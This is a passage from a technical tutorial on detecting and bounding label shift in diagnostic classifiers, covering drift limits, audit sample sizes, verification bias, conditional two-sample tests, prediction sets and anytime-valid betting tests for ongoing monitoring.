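The program with a 20% limit has no solution for target B. Even if a fifth of every class were replaced, at least 0.8 × 20% = 16% of the target would have medium scores, but only 10% do. Unlabeled data can thus show that a drift limit is too low.

To measure the smallest drift that explains the data, we need a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Equivalently, it is the smallest share of cases whose values would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the old diseased and healthy distributions it is 0.6. The average class drift weights each class by its true target prior:

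average class drift = Σ q(y) × distance between q(x | y) and p(x | y), summed over the classes.

Class drifts can cancel when the classes are combined, but they cannot grow, so the average class drift is at least the distance between the target distribution and the old classes mixed at the true prevalence. The user doesn't know that prevalence, but for target B the distance is at least 0.13 at every prevalence, so the average drift must be at least 0.13. The distance is smallest at a prevalence of one third, where the old classes give (0.50, 0.23, 0.27). Moving 13% of all patients from medium to high scores turns this mixture into target B, so an average drift of 0.13 is also enough.

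For the milder variant, with target proportions of (0.54, 0.26, 0.20), the smallest drift is 0.03, while the true average drift is 0.10. For target A, the smallest drift is zero.

Unlabeled data give no useful upper limit on class drift. Target A is compatible with no drift, but also with a population in which everyone with a low score is diseased and everyone else is healthy. In that population, the average class drift would be 0.79.

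Using the smallest possible drift as the limit gives the narrowest range of prevalences, but where that range falls depends on how the user measures drift. For target B, the smallest limit on the average class drift is 0.13, which leaves a single prevalence of one third. If the user instead measures drift by the share of each class replaced, the smallest limit is 50%, and the only prevalence that fits is zero. With a limit of 0.20 on the average class drift, the range for target B is 0.20 to 0.67.

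Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, use this kind of distance to bound the effect of drift. Their problem is to decide, from unlabeled operating conditions, whether a physical system such as a power grid becomes unstable more often than a permitted rate. They assume label shift for features that a neural network learns, then ask what happens if it holds only approximately. They find that drift shifts the rate seen by their test by at most

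average class drift / distance between the two classes.

In the running example the classes are 0.6 apart, so an average class drift of 0.10 could move the prevalence estimate for target A by up to 0.17. The same drift would move the estimate less if the classifier separated the classes better. The table compares the resulting ranges for target A with those for replaced cases.

| Limit on drift | Prevalence if the limit is on the share of each class replaced | Prevalence if the limit is on the average class drift |
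|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.32–0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.23–0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.21–0.55 | 0.07–0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.07–0.66 | 0–0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

The bounds in the last column are wider because the drift can be concentrated in certain patients. A 20% limit on replacement leaves at least 80% of the old share at every score, whereas under a 0.20 limit on the average drift, all of the change could happen to diseased patients with high scores.

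Zheng and colleagues checked their bound on a simulated mass on a spring, where the permitted rate of instability was 10%. They made some cases of one class look like the other and gave the test 2,000 unlabeled conditions. The test usually decided correctly as long as the drift, divided by the distance between the classes, was smaller than the gap between the true rate and 10%. With classes 0.6 apart and a true rate of 15%, for example, the test would usually decide correctly if the drift was less than 0.03.

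### Using outcomes that both populations record

Another outcome can sometimes reveal part of the drift. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (Lee, Jeon and Yang, 2026) considers two groups of children in a federal early childhood program. Researchers recorded kindergarten mathematics scores only for the earlier group, but they had mathematics, literacy and executive-function scores from the end of preschool for both groups. Lee and colleagues call these shared measurements bridge outcomes.

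Their starting point is closer to covariate shift than to label shift, because the quantity that drifts is the outcome given a child's background. They divide this drift into a part that the bridge outcomes share and a residual that the bridge outcomes cannot reveal. If we assume that the shared part affects the outcome and the bridges equally on a standardized scale, the data determine it. The user has to set a limit, κ, on the residual.

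When the outcome and a single bridge are normally distributed, the formulas are simple. The center of the range is the drift in the bridge, rescaled to the outcome's units. The full width is

2κ × (standard deviation of the outcome) × (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the bridge and the outcome among children with the same background. Suppose preschool scores rose by half a standard deviation, r is 0.6 and κ is 0.25. The estimated rise in kindergarten scores is then also half a standard deviation, with a range from 0.34 to 0.66. More children would not narrow this range. A bridge with a higher correlation would.

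Lee and colleagues also derive a version for binary outcomes such as a diagnosis. A hospital that receives biopsy results late could use as a bridge a blood marker that it records for every patient. It should choose the marker for medical reasons before looking at the drift, because comparing several markers first would let it pick the one that gives a preferred answer. Disagreement between markers is a reason to raise κ, but agreement is weaker evidence because a drift in the disease may not show up in any of them.

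### Where does a drift limit come from?

The most direct evidence is drift that users have already measured. A hospital that labeled samples in earlier years can calculate each year's sensitivity and false positive rate, or the whole score distribution of each class. A developer can do the same across several hospitals. The spread of these values shows how much the classes usually change.

Some of that spread is sampling error. Suppose eight hospitals all have a sensitivity of 0.60, and each measures it on 200 diseased patients. The highest and lowest results will still differ by about 0.10 on average. If the user treats all of the observed spread as real variation, the limit will be too loose.

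A limit on drift can also be too tight, because the next period's sensitivity may fall outside the past range. If the true sensitivities in n past periods and the next one behave like random draws from the same distribution, the chance of this is 2 / (n + 1), which is 20% with nine past periods and 5% with 39. Few hospitals have 39 labeled periods, so the user should usually allow more drift than the past range shows.

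Even this calculation fails if the new period is different in kind. In the previous section's Omicron calculation, 40% of the diseased class came to look uninfected, twice the 20% limit used above. A limit based on months of steady prevalence is also questionable when prevalence has just doubled, because Leeflang and colleagues often found that accuracy changes with prevalence.

Knowing what caused the drift can help the user set different limits for different classes. In a new disease wave, the clinic might allow up to 40% of the diseased class to be replaced but assume that the healthy class has not changed. For target A, the linear program then bounds the prevalence between 0.38 and 0.77. The range lies mostly above 0.40 because the main risk is that diseased patients now look healthy.

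Studies from elsewhere can supply a range for a test's performance when local labels are missing. Stoye took his sensitivity range of 0.70 to 0.95 from the medical literature and from the model that Cornell University used to plan its fall 2020 reopening. For reference tests, Obradović suggests drawing on laboratory studies and on experience from use, including autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment. A test may perform worse in a clinic than in a laboratory. PCR, for example, detects the virus almost perfectly in prepared samples but can't detect virus that the swab failed to collect.

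A limit that is too tight can produce a range that excludes the true prevalence. In the milder variant, the true prevalence is 0.40, but a 20% limit on replaced cases gives a range of 0.04 to 0.30. The limit is too tight because about 42% of the diseased class would have to be replaced to explain its loss of high scores. The program still has a solution, so the user cannot tell from the unlabeled data that the limit is wrong.

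Users who can't defend any particular limit on drift can instead ask how much drift would change their decision. Suppose the clinic will hire more staff if prevalence in target A is above 0.30. The inequality for low scores implies that prevalence is above 0.30 as long as less than 11.5% of each class has been replaced. The clinic can then judge whether a change of 11.5% or more is plausible, which may be easier than choosing a limit in advance.

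### Adding sampling error

So far we have treated the target proportions as exact, but in practice the positive rate is an estimate, so both ends of the range are uncertain. Under the first set of limits (sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.70, false positive rate between 0.05 and 0.15), the 95% intervals for prevalence in target A are as follows.

| Target cases | Interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18–0.67 |
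| 1,000 | 0.23–0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.26–0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.27–0.56 |

Each interval extends the range by 1.645 standard errors at both ends, instead of the usual 1.96. The true prevalence can be close to only one end of a wide range, so the interval only needs to allow for error at that end. Lee and colleagues use an interval of this type, and Stoye recommends it for his problem, although his samples were so large that the correction would hardly be visible.

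When the range is narrow, the true value can be close to both ends, and 1.645 standard errors are no longer enough. Obradović uses a method that remains valid in large samples whatever the width of the range. It tests each possible pair of sensitivity and specificity against the data and keeps the pairs it doesn't reject.

Errors in the source estimates also widen the prevalence range. With 200 diseased source cases, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.60 is 0.53 to 0.67, so the clinic's range of 0.50 to 0.70 leaves very little room for actual drift. If the clinic allows for a drift of 0.10 in sensitivity and 0.05 in the false positive rate on top of this sampling error, the range for target A grows from 0.27–0.56 to about 0.22–0.67, even with unlimited target data.

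Sampling error can make the linear program's range too narrow. Each score value adds an inequality, and the tightest one determines the bound. If the score has many values, a few will have unusually low counts by chance, and those will set the bounds or leave the program without a solution. The user can prevent this with confidence intervals, much as Li and colleagues did under label shift, by replacing each q(x) with the upper end of its interval and each p(x | y) with the lower end. If the drift limit is correct and all the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability, the resulting range contains the true prevalence with at least 95% probability. For 1,000 cases from target A, with the source known exactly and a 20% limit on replacement, this widens the range from 0.21–0.55 to 0.14–0.63.

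## How many target labels does it take to check label shift?

True labels for a few hundred target cases can reveal drift that no amount of unlabeled data would show. The number needed depends on which consequence of label shift the user checks, how rare the disease is, and how the user chooses the cases to label.

### Two checks on an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of target cases whose true classes are known, for example from a biopsy or an expert panel. We assume for now that the user picks these cases at random.

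The first check compares the share of diseased cases in the audit with the prevalence a label-shift method estimates from unlabeled data. For target A, that estimate is 0.40. If a fifth of diseased cases look healthy, the true prevalence is 0.50, and a large enough audit will show the difference.

The second check compares the scores of the audited diseased cases with those of the diseased cases in the source data, and does the same for the healthy cases. This tests label shift directly, at least for the score.

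The first check can find drift that makes the prevalence estimate wrong. Only the second check can find drifts that cancel between classes, because these leave the estimate correct. With unlimited labels, the second check would make the first unnecessary, because the prevalence estimate must be right if every class has kept its score distribution. The first check is useful in small audits because every labeled case counts towards it, whatever its class.

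Both checks depend on how the auditors define the disease. If a new guideline counts more patients as diseased but the auditors apply the old one, both checks will pass.

### Sample sizes for a random audit

Let p₀ be the rate that label shift predicts and p₁ the true rate. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the required number of cases is approximately

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

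This treats p₀ as known exactly. Distinguishing a prevalence of 0.50 from 0.40 takes about 191 random labels. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 0.50 from 0.60 takes about the same number, but all from diseased cases. Finding that many diseased cases means labeling about 380 random cases at a prevalence of 50%, about 3,800 at 5%, and about 190,000 at the pneumonia clinic's original 0.1%.

The table applies the formula to the violations that fit target A perfectly.

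| What happened | True prevalence | Random labels for the prevalence check | Diseased cases for the sensitivity check | Random labels that supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of the disease | 0.46 | 529 | 312 | about 680 |
| A fifth of the diseased look healthy | 0.50 | 191 | 191 | about 380 |
| Drifts in both classes cancel | 0.40 | no number is enough | 85 | about 210 |
| The classes become indistinguishable | 0.40 | no number is enough | 21 | about 50 |

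Large errors take few labels to find. In the milder variant, the prevalence estimated from positive calls is 0.20 when the true prevalence is 0.40, and 36 random labels are enough to detect this. The test on unlabeled scores needed about 1,000 cases. Small errors take many more labels, because halving the drift roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.55 takes about 760 diseased cases.

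Comparing the share of diseased patients with low scores can take fewer labels than comparing sensitivity. When a fifth of the diseased look healthy, this share rises from 0.10 to 0.22. Detecting that rise takes only 61 diseased cases, or about 120 random labels, because low scores were rare among the diseased before. A user who expects problems with early or mild disease should therefore choose this comparison before seeing the labels, since choosing the most striking difference afterward would raise the false alarm rate.

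Passing the check rules out only large drifts. With 191 labels, the 95% interval around an audited prevalence of 0.40 runs from about 0.33 to 0.47, so the audit could easily miss the new disease definition.

These sample sizes are also too low, because users have to estimate the reference values from source data. With 1,000 labeled source cases, 200 of them diseased, the label-shift estimate for target A has a standard error of about three percentage points even if unlabeled data are unlimited. Allowing for that error raises the number of random labels needed from 191 to about 700. The effect is worse for sensitivity, because the source value of 0.60 is estimated from only the 200 diseased patients. Detecting a fall to 0.50 would take more than 3,000 diseased target cases. If the clinic still has old source cases, labeling more of them may be the better use of the budget.

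### Choosing cases by score

Users know the score of every target case before they label any, and they can use this to choose cases. In a stratified audit, they decide how many cases to label at each score level and pick those cases at random within the level. Each level then needs a weight, because its share of the audit differs from its share of the population. If W(s) is the share of target cases with score s and d(s) is the diseased share among audited cases with that score, then

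prevalence = Σ W(s) d(s), summed over the scores, and
share of the diseased with score s = W(s) d(s) / prevalence.

Suppose an audit of target A covers 46 patients with low scores, 50 with medium scores and 200 with high scores, and finds that 4, 25 and 160 of them are diseased. The raw counts give a prevalence of 0.64, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.37. Weighting each score group by its share of target A (0.46, 0.24 and 0.30) changes these to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10, exactly as label shift predicts. A user who forgot the weights would therefore reject label shift by mistake.

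Stratifying reduces the number of labels needed because the unlabeled data determine W(s), leaving only the disease rates within each level uncertain. If the user labels cases from each score level in proportion to its share of target A, the prevalence check needs about 123 labels instead of 191.

When the disease is rare, the user can reduce the number of labels needed by labeling a larger fraction of the patients with medium and high scores. At a prevalence of 5%, a good allocation for the sensitivity check assigns about 40% of the labels to low scores, although 67% of patients have low scores. This lowers the requirement from 3,800 labels to roughly 2,500. The reduction isn't larger because sensitivity depends on the diseased patients whom the classifier missed, and they are scattered among many healthy patients with low or medium scores. Labeling only high scores would find diseased patients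 much faster, but it would find none of the ones the classifier missed.

### When only flagged patients get a diagnosis

Many clinics collect target labels from ordinary care, where doctors seldom order a biopsy for a patient who tested negative. This causes partial verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low when the user calculates them from the verified patients alone.

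The bias can be large. Suppose target A has 1,000 patients, and doctors verify all 300 with high scores but only a tenth of the rest. Under label shift, they find 240 diseased patients in the first group and 16 in the second. The apparent sensitivity is 240/256, or 94%, instead of 60%, and the apparent false positive rate is 53% instead of 10%.

A related problem, differential verification, arises when patients with negative results get a different reference test. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the standard angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of an embolism. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the resulting bias can go in either direction.

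Labels from flagged patients alone can refute label shift, as long as doctors verify all the flagged patients or a random sample of them. Under label shift, 80% of target A's positive calls would be correct. If drifts in both classes cancel, only 60% are correct, and 36 flagged patients are enough to detect the difference. If a fifth of diseased patients look healthy, 83% are correct, and detecting the difference takes about 1,100 flagged patients. Under the new disease definition, exactly 80% are correct, the same as under label shift. Verifying flagged patients is therefore a poor way to discover that the classifier has begun to miss disease.

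If doctors verify a known fraction of the unflagged patients at random, the user can correct the bias by weighting. In the example, counting each verified patient without a high score ten times restores the sensitivity of 60%. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a study of rheumatic heart disease with a similar design. Every child who screened positive had a confirmatory heart scan, as did a stratified random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers then filled in the missing diagnoses 70 times with a statistical model based on the screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade.

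Such corrections are unreliable when the verified group includes few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* identifies this weakness and discusses the prostate-specific antigen test, where doctors recommend a biopsy only above a threshold. In the running example, at a prevalence of 5%, 1,000 patients include 30 diseased patients with high scores and 20 without. If doctors verify a tenth of the patients without high scores, they will find about two of those 20. If they find one, the corrected sensitivity is 75%, and if they find four, it is 43%. About 12% of the time they will find none, and the corrected sensitivity will be 100%.

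The usual corrections also assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that verification depends only on information in the records. This assumption fails if a doctor orders a biopsy because a patient looks unwell and doesn't record that impression. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, make the same assumption for two new methods, which resample verified patients according to how likely each was to be verified. They developed these methods partly because an earlier version had low bias but large standard errors.

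*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) covers this harder case. In its examples, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan. Chen, Li and Mao point out that a classifier's error rate among labeled cases may not approach its true error rate, even with unlimited data. Their remedy uses differences between decision-makers and requires that cases be assigned to them more or less at random.

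For example, suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. The first doctor verifies 40 of every 100 patients and finds 25 diseased, so the prevalence is between 25% and 85%, depending on the 60 unverified patients. The second verifies 80 of every 100 and finds 35 diseased, so the range is 35% to 55%. Both doctors see the same population, so the prevalence must be between 35% and 55%. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds for classification error. They also give a condition under which the data determine a single value, but consider it too strong for many applications. A small random audit avoids the problem because the user knows every patient's chance of selection.

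### Testing whole distributions within each class

With images or many features, the user can't compare one rate at a time. The general problem is to test whether two labeled samples have the same distribution of one variable when another is held fixed, which statisticians call conditional two-sample testing.

The number of target labels needed depends greatly on which variable is fixed. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that if the fixed variable is continuous, any test that always keeps its false alarm rate has no useful power against any alternative, meaning it rejects a false hypothesis no more often than it raises false alarms. This limits tests for covariate shift when inputs are continuous, because they compare labels at a fixed input. The theorem doesn't apply to label shift, which compares inputs at a fixed class, because there are only a few classes.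 With both source and target labels, label shift is therefore easier to test than covariate shift.

The same work offers two ways to build tests despite the theorem, both of which require further assumptions or approximations. One converts any test of conditional independence into a conditional two-sample test. The other estimates how many times more common each value of the fixed variable has become, and reweights one sample by that ratio to match the other. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) develops a version of the second method that finds its threshold by permutation, so the user only has to estimate the ratio. Under label shift, the ratio is the importance weight of each class, which the user can calculate from the class counts.

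Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, provide a test for exactly the second check. Their framework, DetectShift, works as follows for changes within classes:

1. Pool the labeled source and target cases and split them into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, train a classifier to tell source from target cases, given both the input and the true class.
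3. Use its predictions to estimate the size of the total change on the test part, and subtract the part due to the class priors.
4. Shuffle the "source" and "target" tags among test cases of the same class, and recalculate the result.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling within classes leaves the class counts unchanged, so a change in prevalence cannot cause a rejection. The false alarm rate is at most the chosen level for samples of any size. This bound accounts for sampling error in the source data, which the formula above leaves out. A poor classifier in step 2 reduces power but doesn't add false alarms. If target labels are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a classifier on the plentiful unlabeled inputs and using its output as a single feature in step 2.

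The subtraction in step 3 is possible because they measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the target and source probabilities. It splits exactly:

total change = change in the priors + average change within the classes.

If a fifth of the diseased people in target A look healthy, the total is 0.25, with 0.22 from the priors and 0.03 from the diseased scores. The second part makes the prevalence estimate wrong by ten percentage points, so it matters even though it is smaller.

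In simulations with 2,500 training cases and 2,500 test cases from each population, the within-class test's false alarm rate stayed near 5% when only the class frequencies changed, and its power rose towards 1 as the distributions within classes changed more. With 500 cases, it was clearly more powerful than the alternatives. It also correctly detected no within-class change in two image datasets and one product review dataset where the researchers had altered only the class frequencies.

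The result was different for a financial dataset that covered a million Brazilians from August 2019 to May 2020, with a label for whether each person would fall behind on a debt. The measured change within the classes grew from the beginning, before the pandemic reached Brazil, so a lender would have been wrong to assume label shift even in fairly normal months. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the early growth to ordinary changes in how people use credit, such as holiday spending and changing interest rates.

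DetectShift needs labeled target cases that represent their classes. If the user stratified the audit by score, the audited diseased cases will have a different score distribution from the source diseased cases even when label shift holds, and the plain shuffling test will tend to reject label shift. To avoid this, the user can either audit at random or build the sampling weights into the test.

### The cost of many classes

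Checking label shift for a 60-class classifier requires labels from every class, and the checks must hold for all classes at once. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) work out how the required number of labels grows in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They aim to build prediction sets that contain the true class at least 90% of the time for every class. Each candidate class c gets a score that is low when the input looks like c, and the set includes c if its score is below a threshold for that class. The best threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores among true members of the class. Label shift would leave these percentiles unchanged, so thresholds set on source data would still work.

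Han and colleagues first show why unlabeled data cannot supply the thresholds in general. They construct two target populations with the same inputs:

- In both, some of the inputs in a region B belong to class c, and they have low scores.
- In the second population only, all the inputs in another region A also belong to class c, and they have high scores.

The second population needs a higher threshold for class c, but the unlabeled data are identical. Suppose A contains 10% of all inputs, and the members of class c in B make up another 10%. In the second population, half of class c is then in A, so covering 90% of the class means including c in at least 80% of the sets for inputs in A. In the first population those inclusions are all useless, and they add 0.08 classes to the average set. Any method without target labels must either accept this cost or fail in the second population. (A set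 that lists every class is always valid, which is why Han and colleagues measure the cost in set size.)

Their audit then finds each threshold from labeled target cases. With K classes, an allowed failure probability δ and m audited cases from a class, it does the following:

1. Divide the failure probability among the classes by setting δ′ = δ / (2K).
2. If 0.9^m is greater than δ′, there are too few cases, so always include this class.
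3. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 0.9 is at least k with probability at most δ′.
4. Sort the m scores and use the kth smallest as the threshold.

All the thresholds are then valid together with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever kind of shift occurred. At δ = 5%, step 2 requires 42 cases per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345 classes.

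Getting thresholds that are accurate as well as valid takes more. To bring every threshold within ε of its best value, the total number of labels has to grow in proportion to

K log K / ε².

The factor K appears because each class needs its own labels, and the factor log K appears because the audit must be right about all the classes at once. Han and colleagues prove that their audit achieves this rate if scores are not too sparse near the threshold, and that no method can improve on it when the number of labels per class is fixed in advance. To prove the second result, they pair up the classes and let a hidden coin flip decide which class in each pair needs the higher threshold. Accurate thresholds would reveal every flip, but too few labels leave some flips undetermined.

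The same logarithm appears in a direct check of label shift. Suppose thresholds set on source data should cover 90% of a class but now cover 77%. Detecting this takes about 53 labeled cases if the user tests only that class, and about 109 if the user tests 60 classes and divides the 5% false alarm rate among them.

Users can't choose cases by true class before labeling them, so they need even more labels when some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues labeled about 31,000 randomly drawn cases, an average of 91 per class. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, an average of 59% of the classes still had too few cases for a finite threshold. Other simulations supported the predicted growth rate, although the constant multiplying it varied by slightly more than the factor of two that Han and colleagues had planned for.

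They also applied source thresholds to real changes in data. The table compares one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each class.

| Change from source to target | Classes | Overall coverage, shared → separate | Coverage of the worst class, shared → separate | Average set size, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 3.9 → 4.7 |
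| Human actions, new camera angle | 60 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 5 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Small photographs with added noise | 100 | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.39 → 0.67 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.19 → 0.86 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

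Under label shift, separate thresholds should cover about 90% of every class. When Han and colleagues simulated pure label shift, coverage of the worst class was about 89%. The much lower values for the new sensor, the noisy photographs and the sketches are therefore hard to reconcile with label shift, though they don't show what changed within the classes. Overall coverage on the sketches was 95%, so an audit that reported only the average would have found nothing wrong.

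A small audit can do worse than no audit. In the study with new people, ordinary thresholds set with 19 target labels per class gave lower coverage in the weakest classes than the old source thresholds did, and matching the source thresholds took about 42 labels per class. Ordinary thresholds don't guarantee coverage for all the classes together. An audit with that guarantee needed 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, to give every class a finite threshold. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149.

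### Using the audit to improve the estimate

After paying for labels, the user will want to use them for the prevalence estimate too. Vaz and colleagues propose a combined estimator for two classes:

combined estimate = w × label-shift estimate + (1 − w) × diseased share in the audit.

The best weight w is the audit's mean squared error divided by the sum of both mean squared errors, so the more precise estimate gets more weight. In tests on the paper's five datasets, with 300 source labels and 10 to 50 target labels, the combination was about as good as the better estimate when one was much more precise than the other. When the two were equally precise, the combination's error was about 30% smaller than that of either estimate.

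This weight assumes that the label-shift estimate has no bias. *Prediction-powered inference* takes a safer approach, which uses predictions for all the unlabeled cases and then corrects them with the labeled ones:

estimate = average predicted probability on unlabeled cases + average of (true label − predicted probability) on audited cases.

The correction removes the predictions' bias even if label shift does not hold, as long as the audited cases are chosen at random. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) also has a version for label shift, which uses labeled source cases and the confusion matrix to build confidence intervals for class proportions. That version needs no target labels, but it assumes label shift, which the audit is meant to check, and its intervals get wider as the number of classes grows.

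The next table compares the methods on target A with 50 random target labels, 1,000 source labels and unlimited unlabeled data. The predicted probabilities are those implied by label shift, and the ranges extend one standard error on each side.

| Method | Label shift holds, true prevalence 0.40 | A fifth of the diseased look healthy, true prevalence 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift estimate alone | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |
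| Diseased share in the audit | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Combined estimator | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |

The combined estimator is the most precise when label shift holds, but it barely moves towards the truth when label shift fails, because the audit gets only about 16% of the weight. The prediction-powered estimate is less precise but correct on average in both cases.

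Under label shift, the prediction-powered correction should be zero apart from sampling error, so testing whether it is zero also gives a more sensitive version of the prevalence check. With 50 labels, this test would detect the healthy-looking fifth about 46% of the time, compared with 31% for the plain audited prevalence. A user who switches to the combined estimator whenever the test passes would still keep the biased answer more often than not.

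## How can the checks be repeated while a classifier is in use?

A clinic that tests label shift every week will get false alarms even if label shift always holds. With a 5% false alarm rate and 52 independent weekly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%,

and the clinic should expect two or three.

The clinic could use a stricter threshold. If each weekly test has a false alarm rate of 0.05 / 52, or about 0.1%, the chance of any false alarm during the year stays below 5%. But with 1,000 patients a week, the chance of detecting the milder variant in any one week falls from 80% to about 30%. The clinic also has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

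Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, doesn't solve the problem either. A standard 5% test repeated on a growing sample has about a 32% chance of raising a false alarm within 52 tests, and that chance keeps rising towards 100% as testing continues. Some drift detectors have a similar weakness. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the popular method ADWIN limits false alarms within a single window of data, but not over the whole stream.

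### Betting against the mixture condition

A betting test lets the clinic check after every patient and stop at any time. Suppose the clinic starts with one dollar of play money and bets against the mixture condition. Each patient's score multiplies the clinic's wealth by the number in the second column.

| Score | Wealth multiplied by | Healthy | Diseased | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
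| Medium | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| High | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average multiplier | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The multipliers come from the testable equality. If a low score counts as 1, a medium score as 6 and a high score as 0, the average count is 1.90 for every mixture of the old classes. The multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × (1.90 − count), so its average is 1 and the bet is fair whenever the mixture condition holds, even if the prevalence changes from one patient to the next.

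Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and its average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The clinic multiplies the e-values together and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20.

This limits false alarms because no stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average. If the clinic stops betting as soon as it has 20 dollars, its expected final wealth is therefore at most one dollar. If it reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, its expected final wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1 dollar. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the clinic continues. This result is Ville's inequality, and tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

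In target B, wealth typically grows by about 6% per patient, so it reaches 20 after about 50 patients. This bet wins only when medium scores are too rare. To detect when they are too common as well, the clinic can put half its dollar on the opposite bet, but it then needs about 62 patients to reach 20 in target B.

The guarantee assumes that the clinic knows the source distributions exactly. With 200 diseased source patients, the 95% interval for the diseased average count of 1.90 runs from about 1.53 to 2.27. Using 1.53 instead of 1.90 in the multiplier protects against this estimation error. The limit on false alarms then rises to about 7.5%, and detecting target B takes about 127 patients.

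Such a simple bet may not be available for images and other complex inputs. The clinic can instead convert each week's p-value, p, into the e-value 1 / (2√p), which averages 1 when p is uniformly distributed. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 2.2, so four such weeks in a row would raise an alarm. Each p-value must be valid whatever happened in earlier weeks. If every test treats the same small source sample as an exact match for the source distribution, sampling error in it can distort them all.

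A low balance doesn't show that the mixture condition holds, because the clinic may have made a poor bet. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a procedure for confirming a good fit from unlabeled inputs. Before monitoring begins, the user fixes the correction, a list of features and a tolerance for each feature. The procedure confirms the fit once confidence intervals that remain valid over time all lie within the tolerances. Choi developed it for covariate shift, but a clinic could also use it to check whether the shares of low, medium and high scores are all within five percentage points of those expected at a prevalence of 0.40. Even if they are, hidden drift could still make that prevalence wrong.

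### Batch size and slow drift

Small batches give earlier results but less power. With 200 patients a week, the test from the section on samples detects the milder variant about a quarter of the time. Over five weeks, the clinic has a 76% chance of detecting it at least once, but also a 23% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. One test on all 1,000 patients has an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false alarm rate. However, the clinic must wait five weeks for the result, and a change that begins in the fifth week affects only a fifth of the batch.

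If the clinic bets after each patient, it doesn't have to choose a batch size, but a long period without drift can delay the alarm. Under label shift at the source prevalence, its wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per patient. After 1,000 such patients, the clinic has less than a trillionth of a dollar left. If the population then changes to target B, an alarm takes about 570 patients instead of 50.

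The clinic can shorten this delay by dividing its dollar into 52 stakes and starting a new bet each week. Its total wealth still begins at one dollar, so the false alarm limit holds for the whole year. When the drift begins, that week's stake has to grow 1,040-fold to reach 20 dollars, which takes about 116 patients.

A test can miss gradual drift if its reference data are updated over time. Suppose the low share plus six times the medium share falls by 0.02 a week, from 1.90 to target B's 1.10 over 40 weeks. With 1,000 patients a week, the difference between two consecutive weeks has a standard error of about 0.11, so a test that compares each week with the previous one would reject barely more often than its 5% false alarm rate. After ten weeks, the sum is 0.20 below the original 1.90, and a single weekly test against that fixed value would detect the difference about three times in four.

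A moving reference helps detect sudden changes, such as those caused by a faulty software update. To check label shift, the clinic should also keep the original source data as a fixed reference. If it replaces the old class distributions with ones estimated from recent labeled cases, it should record how much each replacement differs from the original.

### Confirming a planned correction with labels

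Sometimes a clinic already has a correction in mind, perhaps because a nearby hospital has reported a higher prevalence. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* provides a betting test for such a correction. The test needs labeled target outcomes, and the user must fix the importance weights before seeing the outcomes used in the test.

The null hypothesis is that outcomes follow the source classifier's predicted probabilities. For a patient with input x and true class y, the e-value is

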